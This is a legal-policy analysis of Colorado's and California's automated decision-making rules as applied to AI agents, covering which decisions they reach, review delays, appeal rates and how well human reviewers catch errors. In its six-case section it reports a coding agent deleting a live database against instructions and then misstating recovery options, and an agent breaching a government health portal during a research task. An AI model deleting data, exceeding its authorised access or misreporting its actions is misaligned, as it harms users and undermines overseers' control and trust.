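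### What the regulators have said about agents

The California Privacy Protection Agency addressed AI agents directly in its reply to a comment on its rules. The commenter objected that the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) could cover "emerging agentic AI systems" that automate routine business functions, and that these do not belong under the same rules as systems for lending, hiring or housing. The agency replied that a business that uses such tools as ADMT to make a significant decision must meet the requirements for risk assessments, notices, opt-outs and access. It also said that the definition would not cover low-risk uses. Whether the rules apply to an agent therefore depends on how it is used, as with any other tool.

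Another commenter feared that companies would call their algorithms "AI" to escape the rules, because the agency had removed its definition of artificial intelligence. The agency answered that the requirements also apply to ADMT that uses AI. After businesses complained that the rules might cover software that tracks workers without deciding anything, the agency specified that profiling counts as ADMT only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which also limits when the rules apply to AI agents that monitor people.

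Neither Colorado's Act nor the Attorney General's overview of the rulemaking mentions AI agents. The August draft has provisions on companies that build on other firms' language models, but they concern only documentation. Colorado deployers therefore have to work out for themselves how the general definitions apply to agents, even though the boundary between an action and a decision is unclear.

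### Six cases

The table assumes that each agent acts alone and that the events take place in the state after 1 January 2027.

| What the agent does | Colorado ADMT Act | California ADMT regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects a rental applicant | Covered; she can request human review | Covered if the landlord is large enough; opt-out or appeal |
| Rejects a job applicant | Covered; she can request human review | Covered, but the employer may owe neither an opt-out nor an appeal |
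| Freezes a bank account for suspected fraud | Probably excluded as fraud prevention | Probably exempt because federal privacy law covers the data |
| Ends a gig worker's access | Probably not covered, unless she is legally an employee | Covered if the platform is large enough; opt-out or appeal |
| Deletes a company's database | Not covered | Not covered |
| Enters a system it was not meant to enter | Not covered | Not covered |

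#### The rental agent and the hiring agent

The laws fit these cases best because each ends in a refusal in a field the laws list. The rejected tenant does not have to show that choosing a pay slip was itself a consequential decision, because the rejection that followed was one.

For tenants, the California and Colorado rules differ mainly in which landlords they cover. Zweifel-Keegan expects California's revenue threshold to be about $28 million in 2027, although the state has not published the figure. Colorado's Act has no size threshold and applies to nonprofits, so a housing charity that used an AI agent to choose tenants would have to offer applicants a review in Colorado, but would probably have no obligations to them under California's ADMT rules.

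For job applicants, the difference lies in California's hiring exception, which can leave them with only a notice beforehand and an explanation on request.

#### The frozen bank account

A bank's AI agent freezes a customer's account because her rent payment resembles a known scam. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft counts checking accounts and fund transfers as financial services, and one of its sample notices reads "Bank ABC closed your checking account." The freeze is therefore in a listed field, but the bank will rely on the fraud exclusion.

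If the bank instead closed her account because she was often overdrawn, she could ask for a review. Two customers who lose access to the same kind of account could have different rights, depending on the reason the bank gives.

If the August draft's duty to suspend adverse outcomes during a review applied to fraud controls, a thief could ask for a review and empty the account while the bank investigated. That is a reason to treat fraud differently, but the legislature could have solved the problem by allowing the account freeze to continue during the review. It has already allowed deployers to withhold information that would compromise legally required fraud prevention programmes.

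In California, the customer fails for a different reason. The CCPA exempts data covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and this includes most of what a bank knows about her account. Colorado's ADMT Act provides only that it does not require disclosures that would violate that federal law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado publishes draft ADMT regulations* (2026) predicts that Colorado's rules will influence AI policy more widely because they reach data that California exempts. In this case, however, the fraud exclusion removes much of that advantage.

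The customer would have to rely on her account agreement and on banking law. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, for example, a bank that wrongfully refuses to pay a customer's cheque is liable for the resulting damage. But account agreements commonly let banks freeze suspicious payments, so she may struggle to show that the refusal was wrongful.

#### The gig worker's account

A delivery platform's AI agent might compare a driver's location data with her deliveries, conclude that she marked some as complete too early, and close her account. Colorado's Act excludes independent contractors, so to request human review she would first have to show that the platform controls her work closely enough to make her legally an employee. Even then, the platform might try to avoid review by calling the closure fraud prevention.

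California's regulations cover "independent contracting opportunities", so the platform must offer the driver either an opt-out or an appeal. The regulations have no fraud exception to the opt-out. The driver's position is weaker if the agent leaves her account open but stops offering her deliveries. The regulations cover the allocation of work to employees but not to contractors, so she would have to argue that the platform had in effect ended her contract.

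Other laws fill part of the gap in Colorado. A 2024 statute requires ride-hailing companies to have a policy on deactivating drivers and to let drivers ask for reconsideration. Drivers have this right whether or not software made the decision, so a company cannot avoid it by disputing the software's role.

#### The deleted database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which by his account held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent's messages wrongly stated that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

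Neither state's ADMT rules were in force at the time, and they would not cover the same event in 2027. The agent processed personal data when it deleted the executives' records, but it made no decision about any of them. It also made no decision about Lemkin, its user, who suffered the most direct harm.

A deletion could still lead to a decision that the rules cover. Suppose a rental company's coding agent deletes some applications, and its rental agent then rejects those applicants because their files are incomplete. In Colorado, each applicant could ask for a review and send the documents again. The reviewer could correct the rejection, but the Act would not require her to investigate the coding agent.

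#### The breached portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) and reached public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable, and three other government systems may have been compromised (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

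Australian law governs that incident. If an agent entered a similar portal run by Colorado or California, the ADMT rules probably wouldn't apply, because the answer to the first or second question would be no. Files that contained only aggregate statistics would not be personal data. Even if the agent read individual patients' records, that would not be a decision about the patients. Health care is a listed field, but the agent would not have granted or refused anyone care. Colorado's cybersecurity exclusion would not matter, because it covers technologies that protect systems.

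A right that depends on a request would also have been of little use to anyone affected, because people cannot object to an intrusion they don't know about. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal further delays and worries in Canberra.

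### Were these laws ever meant to cover such conduct?

A defender of the two laws could say that the last two cases are an unfair test, because neither state set out to regulate everything an AI system might do. The Colorado Attorney General describes the 2024 Act as protection against algorithmic discrimination in consequential decisions, and the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) calls it the "Anti-Discrimination in AI Act". Colorado's legislature passed a separate law, the Chatbot Safety Act, to deal with chatbots that might encourage suicide or emotional dependence. California's rules implement a privacy statute.

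This is convincing for the deleted database and the breached portal, where a reviewer would have no decision to overturn. Widening the definitions would not help the people affected, because they need someone to restore their data or tell them who has seen it.

The defence is weaker for the gig worker and the person whose account was frozen. Both received an unfavourable decision and may know something that the agent did not, and a reviewer could reverse either decision. Colorado chose to leave these cases out, and its reasons may be good, but they are unrelated to whether review suits these cases.

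The limits also matter when a company cites its review process as evidence that humans oversee its agents. The company might answer every request for review on time even though the process does not cover its coding, security and research agents.

Other laws apply to those agents, though most of them assume that a person was at the controls:

- **Computer crime.** The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors could use it against someone who told an agent to break in. If the user asked only for health research and the agent found its own way into the portal, they might be unable to show that any person intended the access.
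- **Breach notification.** Both states require businesses to notify residents within 30 days of discovering or confirming certain data breaches. The duty covers only sensitive categories of data, such as Social Security numbers and medical information. It falls mainly on the business that holds the data, which may not know about the breach if the agent's developer stays silent.
- **Data security.** Both states require businesses to take reasonable precautions against the unauthorised destruction of sensitive personal information, as well as its theft. A company that gave a coding agent unrestricted access to its only copy of customers' records might have broken this duty, whether or not anyone had a right to review.
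- **Contract and liability law.** A company whose database an agent deletes can look to its contract with the supplier, but suppliers often cap what they owe. A negligence claim may also fail, because many courts do not award damages for purely financial losses between businesses that have a contract.

Colorado's Act leaves these laws in place, including product liability. It also prevents a business, including one that deploys agents, from escaping liability for a consequential decision by arguing that it used ADMT to make the decision.

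## Whether review comes in time to undo the harm

When an agent wrongly turns someone down for a home or a job, the laws usually cover that decision. In Colorado the person can ask for a human review, and in California they may be able to appeal. But the agent keeps working while they wait, and it may be making the same mistake about other people.

### Eighty days of a faulty agent

The figures in this example are invented. A large property company uses an AI agent to screen rental applicants, and the agent makes 2,000 decisions a day, seven days a week. Then a software update introduces the pay-slip fault, and from that day the agent wrongly rejects 3% of applicants, or 60 people a day. It rejects one woman just after the update.

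In Colorado, suppose the company takes all the time that the adopted rules allow, as Staney reports them.

| Day | What happens | Decisions since the update | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent rejects the woman | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | The company sends her the disclosure | 60,000 | 1,800 |
| 35 | She asks for a review | 70,000 | 2,100 |
| 45 | The company confirms her request | 90,000 | 2,700 |
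| 80 | The company sends her the result | 160,000 | 4,800 |

On day 80, up to 1,800 of the other people may not yet know that they can ask for a review, because the agent rejected them within the past 30 days and their disclosures are not yet due.

The company could be much faster, because checking the woman's pay slips takes a few minutes and the rest of the 80 days is waiting. Software can write the disclosure as easily as the rejection email, so both could go out together. If she asked for a review on day 2 and an employee checked her pay slips on day 5, the agent would have made only 300 wrong decisions by then.

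It could also take longer. Suppose the company ignores her request, she complains, and the attorney general sends a notice of violation on day 90. The company then has 60 days to cure the violation. By the end of that period, on day 150, the agent has made 9,000 wrong decisions. While the court order in the xAI case is in effect, the attorney general cannot open an investigation.

### The same case in California

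If the company offers appeals in California, it has 45 days to answer each one and can extend this to 90. An appeal filed on day 35 may therefore go unanswered until day 80, or until day 125 with the extension. By day 125, the agent has made 250,000 decisions, 7,500 of them wrong.

However, the woman doesn't have to wait for a disclosure, because the notice she received before applying explained how to appeal. If she appeals on day 1, she should have an answer by day 46, by which point the agent will have made 2,760 wrong decisions. To appeal that early, she has to remember the notice, because the company doesn't have to remind her of it when it rejects her.

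If the company offers an opt-out instead, she can use it before the agent reads her file. The company must then decide on her application another way, and an employee who reads it will probably see both pay slips. But the agent still rejects the other 59 people that day, and the company learns nothing about the fault, because an opt-out does not identify a mistake. An appeal comes too late for her to get the flat, but it could show the company what is wrong.

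Opting out after the rejection has neither advantage. If she opts out on day 35, the company must stop using the agent on her information within 15 business days, by about day 56, but the rejection stands.

### What a review can restore

How much the delay matters depends on what the person lost.

| What the agent did | What a successful review can restore | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered a score or closed an account | The score or account, in full | Refusals by others who relied on the score, or payments that failed in the meantime |
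| Cut a benefit or demanded too large a deposit | The money, late | The consequences of not having it, such as a power cut |
| Rejected an applicant, after which someone else got the flat or job | Rarely the same flat or job; perhaps another one | The weeks without a home or wages |
| Disclosed data to others, or refused treatment that could not wait | Nothing | The person's privacy or health |

A score is easy to restore only if nobody has copied it or the data behind it. The October draft of Colorado's rules addressed part of this problem. As Crenshaw describes it, a deployer that did not hold the relevant data had 15 days to list every third party that did and explain how to exercise rights with each. The Chamber objected that businesses could not trace data through all their suppliers that quickly. It asked for 45 days and a duty to name only the company that supplied the data directly.

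The original business may also reuse its wrong result. According to Zweifel-Keegan, California's right of access covers how a business will use the output in future decisions, so the woman could find out whether the agent's income figure will count against her when she next applies.

A late review is more useful when the loss is money, because a late payment is still worth something. In one example in the draft rules, a household loses its subsidy for energy bills. A review can restore every dollar after 80 days, but if the utility disconnected the household in January, the repayment doesn't make up for the time it spent without heat.

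Review can seldom return an apartment or a job to the person who should have had it, but the businesses whose agents can wrong the most people are also the best able to offer a substitute. A company whose agent makes 2,000 rental decisions a day will soon have another apartment free. Offering a wrongly rejected applicant the next suitable one would cost the company very little, although somebody else would then wait longer. A landlord with only one apartment cannot do this.

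Review cannot undo some losses. Suppose a telehealth company's agent wrongly refuses a Colorado patient an appointment about a changing mole. If the company operates only from another state, Colorado's exemption for health-care providers does not apply, and she can ask for a review. But if the mole turns out to be cancer, an appointment on day 80 does not undo the delay. A bank can recall a debt that its agent wrongly referred to a collection agency, but the agency has already seen the customer's balance and may have written to an address the customer shares with other people.

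### What the deployer owes when the reviewer finds a mistake

| Must the deployer... | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| pause the action during the review? | Not under the Act; "where possible" under the August draft rules | No |
| reverse a decision that the reviewer finds wrong? | Not expressly, but it must reconsider the decision | Not expressly, but the reviewer must have authority to change it |
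| pay compensation? | No | No |
| correct the same mistake in other people's cases? | No | No |

The lack of an express duty to reverse a wrong decision is probably the least serious of these gaps. A company that found the second pay slip and did nothing could hardly claim to have reconsidered, and it would gain little by refusing to correct the decision.

Compensation is a bigger problem. Colorado's attorney general enforces the ADMT Act through the state's Consumer Protection Act, which lets a court order a business to restore people injured by a deceptive practice to their original position. But a wrong rejection does not by itself violate the ADMT Act, whereas withholding the notice, the correction or the review does. A court might therefore order the company to carry out reviews it had refused, and still have no basis under this Act for compensating the 4,800 people the agent rejected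 by mistake.

### From one case to the whole system

A review may do much more for other people than for the person who asked for it, if it leads someone to recognise a fault in the agent and the company repairs it. Suppose the reviewer traces the woman's rejection to the fault, and the company repairs the agent on day 80. If nobody would otherwise have noticed the fault that year, the repair prevents 17,100 wrong rejections in the remaining 285 days. To help the people already rejected, the company also has to find them and reopen their cases.

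#### Recognising the fault

An employee who handles only one request may take the missing pay slip for a one-off mistake. A team that handles every request is more likely to notice that three in a week were all about second pay slips. SIFMA asked Colorado to let firms receive and review requests through one central process instead of a separate channel for each product. Its members presumably wanted to save money, but a central process would also help firms notice such patterns.

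#### Repairing the agent

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) lets the company correct the agent as part of the review. The company could instead approve the woman's application based on her pay slips and leave the agent unchanged. That may well be the cheapest response to a complaint, because it satisfies the person who complained and avoids an investigation. It also ends in a full reversal, which the draft treats as a sign that the review was meaningful.

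The draft also requires disclosures to state the principal reasons for a decision accurately, which makes this riskier for the company. Once the reviewer has found the fault, the company knows that some people it tells "your income is below our minimum" earn enough. If it keeps sending that reason to applicants with two jobs without checking their files, it is arguably giving false reasons knowingly, and it can lose the 60-day cure period for a knowing violation. The company would then have to repair the agent or check those files by hand. This is the closest Colorado comes to imposing a duty to fix the system, and it depends on whether the adopted rules kept the accuracy requirement.

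#### Telling other businesses

If the company bought the agent from a developer, other landlords' agents may have the same fault. Colorado's Act requires a developer to notify each deployer, within a reasonable time, of changes to a covered system's limitations or to the measures that reduce its risks. The property company does not have to report the fault to the developer, though it probably would if it wanted the agent repaired.

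#### Finding the people already rejected

This step used to be slow, but an agent's speed makes it easier. The company could run the repaired agent on the 160,000 old applications and pick out those whose result changes. Colorado's ban on automated help would probably not prevent this, because it applies to reviews that people have requested. An employee who spent ten minutes on each of the 4,800 files would need 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, which is substantial work but small for a business that processes 730,000 applications a year.

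Neither state requires this search. Colorado's legislature dropped the duties to manage risk across a whole system, as Davis Polk notes. In California, numerous complaints can oblige a business to update its risk assessment within 45 days. If complaints became numerous enough on day 80, the update would be due by day 125, after another 2,700 wrong rejections. The update might not lead to a repair. The California Privacy Protection Agency deleted a requirement to explain how each safeguard addresses the negative impacts in the assessment, so a business could list the fault and a safeguard without showing that the safeguard would fix the fault.

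#### Evidence for the attorney general

The review also leaves records that an investigator could use. The compliance records that Colorado requires may include system version numbers, logs of changes and documents about "material mitigation changes". Suppose a reviewer wrote on day 80 that the agent ignores second pay slips, and the log records no fix until day 200. The attorney general could then show that the company knew about the fault while the agent wrongly rejected another 7,200 people.

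But the company does not have to send these records to anyone. The attorney general would have to ask for them, and would need a reason, such as a complaint. People who lost their review or never got one might complain, but those whose review succeeded have little reason to.

### Laws that stop the action first

Some older laws avoid much of this delay by making the decision-maker wait before acting.

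Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is the clearest example. Federal rules generally require a state to send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces someone's coverage. If the person asks for a hearing before the change takes effect, the state must normally continue their coverage until it decides the case. If they lose, the state may try to recover what it spent in the meantime. The state can shorten the notice to five days if it has evidence of probable fraud. Colorado's ADMT Act, by contrast, may exclude fraud cases from review altogether.

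If an agent wrongly marked 60 people a day to lose Medicaid coverage, those who objected in time would stay covered while they waited for a decision. People who didn't open the letter would lose coverage, as they would under a right to review.

The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires employers to wait before rejecting an applicant because of a background report. The employer must first give her a copy of the report and a summary of her rights. The Act does not specify how long the wait must be, but Federal Trade Commission staff once suggested that five business days would be reasonable, and many employers use that figure. In that time, an applicant can point out, for example, that a conviction in the report belongs to someone else with the same name.

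This pause is weaker than Medicaid's. The employer does not have to keep the job open while the reporting company investigates, which can take 30 days or more. The rule also covers only reports from outside companies, so it would not help a candidate if the employer's own agent misread their CV.

The suspension in Colorado's August draft would come too late for the woman the property company rejected. It would start on day 35, when she made her request, and by then somebody else would probably have been living in the flat for weeks.

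The suspension would work better where the deployer announces the outcome in advance. The draft requires a disclosure to state the date the outcome takes effect, if there is one. In one example, a bank tells a customer that it will refer her debt to collectors on 1 January 2029. If she asked for a review before that date, the bank would have to delay the referral if possible. But the draft sets no minimum period between the disclosure and the effective date, so a deployer could cut off a subsidy on the day it sent the letter, or earlier. A ten-day minimum would make the rule much more like Medicaid's.

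If the adopted rules kept the suspension requirement, a business could argue that the attorney general had invented a duty, since the Act contains no requirement to suspend decisions. The Chamber made that kind of argument against several other provisions. The attorney general could answer that a review is hardly an opportunity for "reconsideration" if the deployer has already made the outcome irreversible.

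### What a pause would cost

Companies buy agents partly for their speed, and a pause reduces it. *Colorado Recalibrates AI Compliance Rules*, an article from USFN, an association of law firms that work for mortgage lenders, warns that human intervention after a dispute can slow the whole process. That delay might keep a family behind on its mortgage in its home long enough to correct a mistake. It would also give people with no real case a reason to request a review, since each request would gain them up to 45 days.

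The cost depends heavily on the length of the pause. Suppose a flat rents for $1,800 a month, or $60 a day, and the agent finds a tenant a week sooner than an employee would, which is worth $420 to the landlord. Holding the flat for two days after a rejection costs $120, which leaves most of that gain. Holding it for a 45-day review costs $2,700, more than six times the gain. The next applicant also has to wait for a home that she may well be entitled to.

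A two-day hold would help only people who object within two days, so the rejection email would have to give the reason and a way to reply, and an employee would have to answer just as quickly. For a single flat, a short hold with a fast check is therefore far more practical than one that lasts as long as Colorado's deadlines allow.

Longer pauses make more sense when the person already has what she stands to lose. If a tenant keeps paying rent while she stays during a review, the landlord loses little. A bank that has waited months for an overdue card payment can usually wait another 45 days. But if a store refuses to give a shopper a credit card, a pause doesn't help her, because she never had the card.

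A company could also pause the agent after a review reveals a fault. Stopping it completely would be expensive, because employees would have to process 2,000 applications a day, seven days a week. At ten minutes each, that would take about 2,333 hours a week, or 58 full-time employees. But if only 100 applicants a day have more than one pay slip, the company could send just those files to people and let the agent handle the rest. That would take about three full-time employees until the developer repaired the fault. If they read the files carefully, they would prevent all 60 wrong rejections a day.

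## Whether people appeal and whether reviewers correct errors

A company learns from a review that an agent is faulty only if someone requests the review and the reviewer recognises the mistake. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the requirements in both Colorado and California start on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet measure how often either happens under the new rules. The available evidence comes from older appeal systems and from experiments in which people check a computer's advice, and hardly any of it concerns AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who supervise agents, reports that most work on oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks.

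### How many people appeal

The best figures come from health insurance, because federal rules require many insurers to report their refusals and appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers the private plans that serve more than half of people on Medicare. These plans often require a doctor to get the insurer's approval before treatment. In 2024, they refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals that were appealed.

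Appeals are much rarer in the insurance marketplaces created by the Affordable Care Act. According to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), insurers on the federal marketplace denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of these denials, and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. Only 4% of the upheld denials went on to an outside reviewer.

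The marketplace figures cover bills for treatment the patient had already received, and a quarter of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as a duplicate claim. Many of these patients may have had nothing to gain from an appeal. The Medicare figures are more comparable to the rental case, because the patient still wants what the insurer has refused.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures, which are for 2025. The largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans run by private companies and 43% in the federal marketplace. The Medicare figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reversals have become less common since 2024. Insurers did not have to report how many people appealed.

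One reason few people appeal is that many don't know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of consumers believed they could appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among marketplace customers, 34% knew about this right, compared with 58% of people on Medicare.

Rejected tenants may appeal less often than Medicare patients. A patient has a doctor who knows the case, has a professional interest in it and can file the appeal, but a tenant has to appeal alone while looking for another apartment.

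Even a low appeal rate could reveal a fault in an agent that handles many applications, though. Suppose an agent wrongly rejects 60 applicants a day. At the Medicare rate, about seven of them would ask for a review, and the landlord's staff would soon notice that all seven had two jobs. At the marketplace rate (about 0.3%), one would ask every five or six days. That might still expose the fault within a month or two, but nearly everyone the agent wrongly rejected would get no correction. A landlord who wrongly rejects two people a year would probably never hear from either.

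### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

People who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, so we can't conclude from the Medicare figures that about 80% of all refusals are wrong.

At the 2024 rates, patients appeal 115 of every 1,000 refusals, and the insurer reverses 93 and upholds 22. Nobody reviews the other 885. If all of those were correct, the insurer made 93 mistakes, an error rate of about 9%, but if all were wrong, the rate was about 98%. The true rate can't be narrowed within that range from the appeals alone.

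The true error rate is probably well below 80%, since doctors are more likely to appeal when they expect to win. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked documents the doctor supplied later. But some people with excellent cases never appeal because they are ill, do not understand the decision letter or give up.

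Overturn rates also depend on who runs the appeals. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, while Kaiser reversed 51.0%. If a landlord reported that reviewers had reversed 90% of an AI agent's appealed rejections, the agent might be making many mistakes, the reviewers might be lenient, or the review form might be so difficult that only people with very strong cases completed it.

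Finding the error rate requires checking decisions that nobody challenged. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 default judgments in Los Angeles debt cases. Courts grant default judgments when defendants do not respond, and only 6% of people sued over debts there respond. Of the judgments audited, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have been for a smaller amount, and 32% contained errors that the company suing should have had to correct before getting a judgment. A count of successful defences would have missed all of these errors because the defendants had not contested the claims.

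A landlord could run a similar check, though neither state's review right requires it. An employee who spent ten minutes on each of 200 unchallenged rejections would need only about 33 hours.

### Whether people receive the notice

People can't ask for a review if they don't know that software took part in the decision. New York City's experience suggests that many may not find out.

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on automated hiring tools. Employers that use a covered tool must publish the results of a yearly bias audit and notify candidates before using it. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

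The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law lets employers send the notice by post or email instead of putting it on a website. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored its duties.

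Colorado and California also let the business decide first whether the rules apply, though Colorado's presumption makes it harder for an employer to conclude that they don't.

### Experiments in which people followed the machine

Suppose the applicant gets her notice and asks for a review. The employee who opens her file will see that the agent rejected her, and this may influence how the employee judges the evidence.

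Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of Washington, tested such influence in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They gave 528 people in the United States a job description and five CVs, and asked them to pick three candidates within four minutes. Four of the CVs were about equally good, two belonging to white men and two to Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified.

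Without advice, participants chose white and other candidates at about the same rate. When a simulated AI system recommended only one racial group for a high-status job, about 90% of participants' selections favoured that group. When the system's bias was moderate, their choices closely matched it. Participants who called the advice poor were still influenced by it.

These results are a poor guide to the pay-slip case. The candidates were equally qualified by design, so nothing in the CVs could show that a recommendation was wrong. The system never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment did not test whether people would catch an obvious mistake. In the pay-slip case, the reviewer has evidence that contradicts the agent. The experiment is a better guide to cases that call for judgement, such as whether a gap in someone's rental history should count against her.

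*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed in an earlier task. Some participants had no AI advice, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those using the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

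The professionals followed advice from both systems equally often. Without AI, they slightly favoured women. The fair system removed this preference, and the generic one turned it into a preference for men, so the warning did not protect women from the biased advice.

However, the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this tendency to reject a machine's advice algorithm aversion. They also found that people used their freedom to favour the kinds of applicant they already preferred. This supports Huq's worry that reviewers may add errors of their own.

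The two experiments differ in how strongly people followed the machine, perhaps because the American participants had to choose quickly between equal candidates. But in both, people did not reliably filter out bad advice. Green reviewed 41 oversight policies and reached much the same conclusion.

The effort needed to correct an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checking labels suggested by an AI system were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. If a landlord's software let employees confirm a rejection with one click but required a form, a written reason and a manager's signature to reverse it, they would probably confirm more rejections, whatever the evidence in the files.

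### Cases in which people caught errors

People can do better than a machine when they have information it lacks. The best-known example is from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report. A technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores, and the staff did not know.

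In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores that staff saw with the scores that the tool should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds for doubting the score. Although the study covers one county and does not show that every override was right, it examined experienced workers making real decisions.

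A rental applicant who asks for a review and points to her second pay slip gives the employee the same kind of advantage. The experiments above may underestimate how well people review decisions on request, because no participants received a complaint from the person affected.

In an experiment, the Los Angeles team, Worledge and colleagues, also trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then had them check debt cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. Half of the reviews used an AI tool that marked whether a case met each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 25.9% less time per requirement. They accepted some of its mistakes but caught most.

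### Michigan's fraud system

Notice and review both failed at Michigan's unemployment agency. Its MiDAS software compared what employers and claimants reported. When an employer reported earnings for a whole quarter, the software could spread them evenly across the weeks, so someone who lost her job halfway through the quarter appeared to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

The agency then sent the claimant a questionnaire and gave her ten days to answer. If she did not, the software could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. Many claimants learned of the accusation only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had passed. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount.

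People had the right to appeal throughout, but it did little for those who had never seen the notice. Colorado's 30-day deadline for disclosures would not by itself prevent this, because a landlord could send the disclosure on time to a portal that the applicant last opened on the day she applied.

Staff took part in a further 22,589 fraud cases, with an error rate about half that of the software alone. The lower rate does not prove that staff corrected half the errors, because they may have handled different kinds of cases. Thousands of false accusations can still go uncorrected when staff are involved. The software had already marked these cases as suspicious, which gave employees a reason to look for fraud, and the claimant's explanation was often missing from the file.

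### Uber's drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans were really involved in Uber's decisions to close the accounts of several drivers it accused of fraud. The drivers argued that these were solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that two members of a specialist team in Kraków had to agree to close an account.

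A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not explained their qualifications or knowledge, and nobody at the company had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The appeal court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had made the decisions.

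The court looked at what the company could prove about the two people and their work, rather than at the requirement that both agree, which would satisfy many policies on paper. Colorado's August draft would require deployers to record much of this, including the reviewer's training and the times of the review. In a comment published by Contestability, Kerry Thornhill asked for records made at the time of the decision, which are harder to invent once a dispute has begun.

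The drivers got this far because European law let them sue, which Colorado's Act does not.

### Which parts of Colorado's standard the evidence supports

The evidence is uneven for the Act's requirements and for the independence requirement and ban on automated help that the August draft adds. It is strongest for the duty to look at primary evidence. The call workers in Allegheny County had such evidence, and the participants in the hiring experiment did not.

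#### Training

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Training may explain the difference, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and they were no more willing to follow correct advice. The professionals in the European experiment were experienced, yet their decisions still reflected the system's bias.

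The content of the training probably matters more than its length. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends practice on cases known to be wrong. A landlord could add a few files with planted errors to the reviewer's queue each month and count how many she catches. Colorado's August draft does not include such practice in its training topics.

#### Independence

Independent review may lead insurers to reverse more of their own refusals, though no experiment described here compares independent reviewers with others. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid plans and marketplace insurers face no such automatic check. According to KFF, the federal health department's inspector general has suggested that this check may make Medicare Advantage insurers examine their refusals more closely. That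 could help explain why they reverse 67% of appealed refusals, while the others reverse fewer than half. But the programmes also differ in other ways, such as the patients they cover.

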